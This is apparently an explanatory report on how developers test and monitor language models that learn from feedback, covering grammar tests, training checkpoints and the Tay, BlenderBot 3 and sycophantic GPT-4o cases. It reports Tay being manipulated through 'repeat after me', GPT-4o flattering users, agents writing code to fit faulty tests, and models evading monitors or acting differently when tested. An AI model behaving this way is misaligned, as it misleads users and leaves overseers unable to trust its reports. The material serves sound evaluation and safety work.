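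Part of this comes from sentence length. The web model's sentences were 15 to 20 words long. If each word has a 4% chance of being wrong, a five-word sentence has no mistakes 82% of the time, and an 18-word sentence only 48%. But the model trained on short web sentences also did much worse than the one trained on speech to children, so length can't be the full explanation.

One of two ways to read the results with parents' feedback is that the models learned no new grammar and only changed how often they produced each kind of sentence. Suppose half of a model's sentences are statements like "he is a turtle", which it gets right 95% of the time, and half are questions, which it gets right 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If rewards lead it to produce 80% statements, its accuracy rises to 87%, although it is no better at either kind of sentence. Liu and colleagues controlled for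 sentence length, but not for a change in the mix of sentence types.

The other reading is that the models learned some grammar, but mainly about their own mistakes, which BLiMP and Zorro only partly cover. Liu and colleagues favour neither. They accept that the flat scores are evidence against a general improvement in grammar, but think it is too early to rule one out.

A test built from the models' own errors would do much to settle the question, especially if combined with withheld sentences. Before the reward stage, researchers could collect a model's errors and turn them into minimal pairs, such as "he is a lion" and "he a lion", with many different nouns. They would leave every sentence containing "they" out of the reward stage. Afterwards, they would give the model the same openings as before, so that it couldn't improve by choosing easier sentences. The openings would include some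 with "they". A second model would go through the same training with the rewards shuffled among its sentences, to show the effect of the extra training alone.

If the model had changed only its habits, its accuracy on each kind of opening would stay the same. If it had learned that English requires a verb there, it should do better on the new pairs and produce "they are lions" more reliably, despite never being rewarded for that sentence. A model that improved with "he" but not with "they" would have learned a better template. The existing evidence slightly favours habits, because the model with the largest gain also produced "we are a good boy". No one has yet run an experiment to settle the question.

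| Claim | Suitable test | Main way to be fooled |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers grammatical sentences | Minimal pairs matched for meaning | The right sentence has commoner or fewer words |
| It can extend a pattern to new words | Invented words | The same kind of answer is always right |
| It can recombine what it knows | Withheld combinations | The combination occurred in training in another form |
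| The network contains certain information | A probe with a control task | The probe did the learning |
| The network uses that information | An intervention | Any change of that size would have altered the output |
| The model converses better | Ratings by people or a separate judge, without knowing which model spoke | The judge also supplied the reward |
| Feedback taught it grammar | Pairs built from its own errors, and sentence types left out of the reward stage | The model switched to easier sentences |

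## How can developers follow what a system is learning while it learns?

Developers usually follow what a model is learning by saving checkpoints, copies of the model at set points in training, and giving each one the same tests. Suppose two models both get 80% of minimal pairs right after reading 100 million words. One had reached 78% by 10 million words and hardly improved after that, while the other was still near chance at 60 million and then improved quickly. The first learned most of its grammar from roughly the amount of language a young child hears, and the second might improve further with more text. Testing only the finished models would miss this difference, along with anything that either model learned and then lost.

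### The BabyLM checkpoints

For the 2025 BabyLM competition, Charpentier and colleagues asked entrants for a checkpoint after every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. These word counts include repeated text. A model with a corpus of 100 million words finishes its first pass at the 19th of these 28 checkpoints, so the last nine show what it gains from rereading.

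To save computing time, entrants tested the earlier checkpoints on only a fifth of each test's questions. That is plenty for BLiMP, which has tens of thousands of pairs. But it would cut a two-choice test with 1,000 questions to 200, where a model guessing at random will often score three or four percentage points above or below 50%.

Every model's scores on minimal pairs rose as it read more text. Scores on the test that compares a model's past tenses for invented verbs with people's stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to climb. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may have moved from memorising verbs, or from overextending a rule, to generalising properly. The scores alone don't show which, but developers could find out by testing checkpoints from the flat period. A model that overextended the regular rule would prefer "-ed" for every invented verb,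 while a model that had only memorised verbs would have no such consistent preference.

Scores for tracking which objects are in which box started high, fell and rose again, most clearly in models trained on the larger corpus. This looks like the U-shape in children's use of "went", but the cause may be different. After a million words of training, a model is unlikely to be able to follow objects through a series of moves. Its early score more likely comes from an irrelevant preference, such as one for shorter answers, that happens to favour the right option. On other tests, including one that compares surprising words with the words that slow human readers down, scores had no clear relation to the amount of training text.

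### When does a model learn a word?

Researchers can also track how a model learns individual words by measuring each word's surprisal, which is higher for less probable words. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. As the model learns a word, the word's average surprisal falls.

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) used this decline to give each word an age of acquisition. They took 611 words from a checklist where parents mark the words their children say, and trained four kinds of network on books and Wikipedia.

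1. At about 200 points in training, they averaged each word's surprisal over as many as 512 passages that the network had not trained on.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to these averages:

   surprisal = low + (high − low) / (1 + exp(k(t − m)))

   where t is the logarithm of the number of training steps, m is the midpoint of the fall and k is its steepness.
3. They found where the curve crosses a cutoff, halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the network ever reached for that word.

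With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, a random guess has a surprisal of 15 bits. If the lowest surprisal for "walk" is 7 bits, the cutoff is 11, halfway between the two. If the curve crosses 11 after 10,000 steps, the network's age of acquisition for "walk" is 10,000 steps. Because the cutoff depends on the network's own best performance, even a word it never predicts well gets an age. Ma and colleagues, who used a similar measure for their student model, note that it measures how fast a model acquires a word, not how well.

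A word's age of acquisition in children is the age at which half of them say it. Chang and Bergen compared what predicts early word learning in children and in language models.

| Property of the word | Children | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Slightly earlier | Much earlier |
| Long | Later | Earlier |
| Refers to something concrete | Earlier | No effect |
| Occurs in long sentences | Later | Later in three of the four |
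| Word class | Nouns first, function words such as "the" last | Adjectives and verbs before nouns in two, no difference in the others |

Frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation between words in the networks, but only 1% in children. The figure for children is low partly because it mixes word classes. For example, "the" is among the most common words children hear but among the last they say. Within a class, frequency matters a good deal. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, Portillo López (2026) found that children tend to learn nouns earlier when adults say them to children more often, with a correlation of −0.59 between frequency and age of learning across 225 Spanish nouns.

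Chang and Bergen see the differences as a sign of how much children rely on interaction and their senses. Their networks were also trained on far more language than children hear, and of a different kind, which could explain part of this. But the differences remain in models trained on about as much language as a child hears. In the first BabyLM competition, entrants used their models to predict when children learn each word. The predictions were off by about two months on average, and Warstadt and colleagues report that no entry beat the organisers' baseline. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the order in which models learn words doesn't improve predictions of when children learn them, once researchers account for each word's frequency, concreteness and class.

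Portillo López tested surprisal from three finished models. Word frequency and length together explained 37.5% of the variation, and surprisal explained at most another 1.1%. Surprisal from one of these models did predict how long adults look at a word when reading, so a measure that predicts adult reading can still explain little about how children learn words.

The pace of learning differs too. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed repeated reports on 1,841 children. In his model, a child's odds of saying a given word grow in proportion to

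age^κ

If κ is 1, each hour of listening counts the same at any age. Estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a child has a 20% chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months. By 22 months, that chance would rise to 22% if κ were 1 and to 41% if κ were 10.6.

For GPT-2 models trained on speech to children, the corresponding figure was about 1. Frank measured it across training checkpoints, but a checkpoint is an imperfect stand-in for a younger child. A half-trained model may already have seen the whole corpus, while a two-year-old has not yet heard the speech of the next two years. He therefore also trained separate models to completion on amounts from 500,000 to 24 million words, and found no speed-up there either.

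Children's memory and processing improve as they grow, and they use the words they know to work out new ones. Frank does not settle whether changes in how caregivers interact with children also contribute. Comparing children with models calls for some caution because the children's figures come from what parents hear them say, and so include progress in speaking, which doesn't affect a model's surprisal.

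### Following features inside the network

Two checkpoints can get the same score in different ways, so researchers look inside them. One approach is to choose a feature in advance and measure it repeatedly during training. Desai and Nair did this with the direction that represents a filler such as "who". After 100 million words, a direction learned from rare sentences like "the author, the teacher liked" transferred better to questions than one learned from questions did to the rare sentences. The difference disappeared at later checkpoints, so a test of the finished model alone would have missed it.

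The other approach is to let a program find the features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, and people then try to name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 12 in one list doesn't correspond to feature 12 in the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that a list made for the finished model fails on early checkpoints.

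Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a crosscoder, which learns one list for several checkpoints at once. For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would weaken the model's preference for the right verb in sentences like "the dogs are asleep", and then calculated

share at a checkpoint = size of effect there / sum of its sizes at all checkpoints

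If the effect is 0.1 at the first checkpoint, 0.6 at the second and 0.3 at the third, the shares are 10%, 60% and 30%, so the feature matters most in the middle of training.

In a Pythia model with a billion weights, accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. It barely changed from there through 286 billion tokens, but the model's internal features kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, many important features responded to particular word fragments, such as the "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion, one responded to plural nouns that refer to people. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint. In a multilingual model, features specific to one language gradually gave way to features shared across languages.

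The method therefore finds changes that a test score misses, though mostly after the score has levelled off. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that naming features is partly subjective and that early checkpoints are hard to interpret. Some of what researchers find may also have little effect on the model's predictions. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) broke down the activity of seven models into components at eight checkpoints each. They needed 73% of the components to reproduce the activity closely but only 6.6% to keep the models' predictions nearly the same.

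### Do internal signs come first?

An internal sign would be most useful if it appeared before behaviour changed. A few studies report such signs, but none involved a system that learns language through conversation. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) describes a reasoning model in which an internal signal passed a preset threshold while the model still solved only 2.5% of new two-step problems. The researchers say this result should be interpreted narrowly. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), a signal inside an image model departed from its normal course about eight passes through the data before accuracy did. But the researchers ran each condition only once and chose the thresholds afterwards, and in one case the early departure came before an improvement.

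A larger test was less encouraging. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) applied standard alarm methods to internal signals from networks known to get worse during training. The best combinations of method and signal, picked with hindsight, gave a timely alarm in 9 of 26 declines and also went off in some healthy runs.

Behaviour can also change while the internal signal stays the same. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's first-try success from 58.0% to 61.3%, but a probe for errors in its reasoning worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints. The same method could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones by their activity at the output, so it could detect change. For now, internal signals are better for explaining a change in behaviour than for predicting one.

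### Tay

When a company trains a model on its users' conversations, strangers supply the training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay joined Twitter in March 2016. Its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Some of this involved no learning, because Tay would post whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me", as The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) explains. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay later produced offensive posts of its own, but Microsoft's statements don't make clear how much of that came from Tay's conversations. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote that the company had prepared for many types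 of abuse but had overlooked this one.

Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted about drugs, and Microsoft shut it down again.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, partly to collect conversations for training. Users could mark each message with a thumb up or down and give a reason. The technical report *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that Meta trained the bot in large separate batches, so feedback could not change it immediately. This gave the developers time to inspect the data before training on it.

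Meta AI's announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), describes filters for offensive language and a method that learns from users' behaviour across conversations which of them to trust. Meta acknowledged within days that the bot still produced some offensive replies. Users had flagged only 0.11% of its messages as inappropriate.

That figure was unreliable. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) paid people to check samples of the bot's messages. These raters judged about 1.1% inappropriate, ten times as many as users had flagged. They also considered many of the flagged messages good, including 53% of those flagged as nonsensical and 46% of those flagged as inappropriate. About 30% of users had been hostile or had tried to provoke the bot.

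Users had marked 26,747 of the bot's messages as nonsensical, but about 14,000 of these were good replies, which would have been penalised if the bot had been trained to avoid every marked message. Xu and colleagues instead trained a reward model on both the users' feedback and the paid ratings, and used it to decide which replies to encourage. Raters judged 94.4% of the new version's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the old one.

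### The flattering ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It had first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

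OpenAI ran far more checks than Microsoft had described for Tay. It used automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experts, and a small user trial. The automated results looked good and the trial users liked the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

The trial could not have corrected the mistake, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial as well. The same problem arises when one model both supplies the reward and judges the result, except that here users fill both roles.

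By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for flattery, promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and planned an early trial for volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

### What to do at each update

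These cases suggest that developers should run the same tests on every version and add a permanent test whenever the public finds a fault, as OpenAI did with flattery. They should also keep some test questions secret, as BabyLM does.

People also need to read samples of what the model writes. Meta's raters found problems that users had not reported, and OpenAI's experts noticed something nobody had written a test for. It helps to show readers the old and new versions' answers to the same prompts without saying which is which. They should judge whether each answer is accurate and useful, because asking only which one they like would have favoured the flattering version of ChatGPT.

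Developers have to check how reliable feedback is before training on it. Removing hostile users isn't enough, because sincere users also reward the wrong things.

A gradual release limits the harm from faults that the tests miss, but it catches common faults better than rare ones. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in a trial of 1,000 conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, the same fault would occur about 1,000 times. Developers therefore have to keep watching after the full release and keep the previous version ready to restore. They also need a safeguard, which Microsoft evidently lacked, against putting a withdrawn version back online.

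### Watching a training run

Leading laboratories monitor models during training, especially during reinforcement learning, when behaviour can change quickly. Engineers generally watch the reward, the length of the answers and how far the model has moved from its starting point, and they run automated tests on saved checkpoints. A large run produces far more text than people can read, so laboratories use other models to search it for cheating or deception and pass suspicious cases to staff.

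A drop in reward can be a late sign of trouble. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, describes runs in which an agent's number of turns per task jumped and its reward collapsed about fifteen training steps later. It recommends saving a checkpoint as soon as the number of turns passes about one and a half times its usual level, then reducing the size of the training steps. The threshold is a rule of thumb, but turns are easy to count.

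A high reward doesn't show that a model is learning the right thing. The agents that wrote code to fit a faulty test would have earned full reward from a program that checked only whether the test passed. Averages can also hide a serious fault that appears in very few conversations, and a model that can recognise when it is being tested may behave differently the rest of the time.

Monitoring can become less informative when developers act on it. If they penalise every answer that the monitoring model flags, training favours answers that it doesn't flag. Some of those will be honest, and others will contain the same deception in a form that the monitoring model misses. The number of flags falls in both cases, so developers need a second check that isn't used in training.
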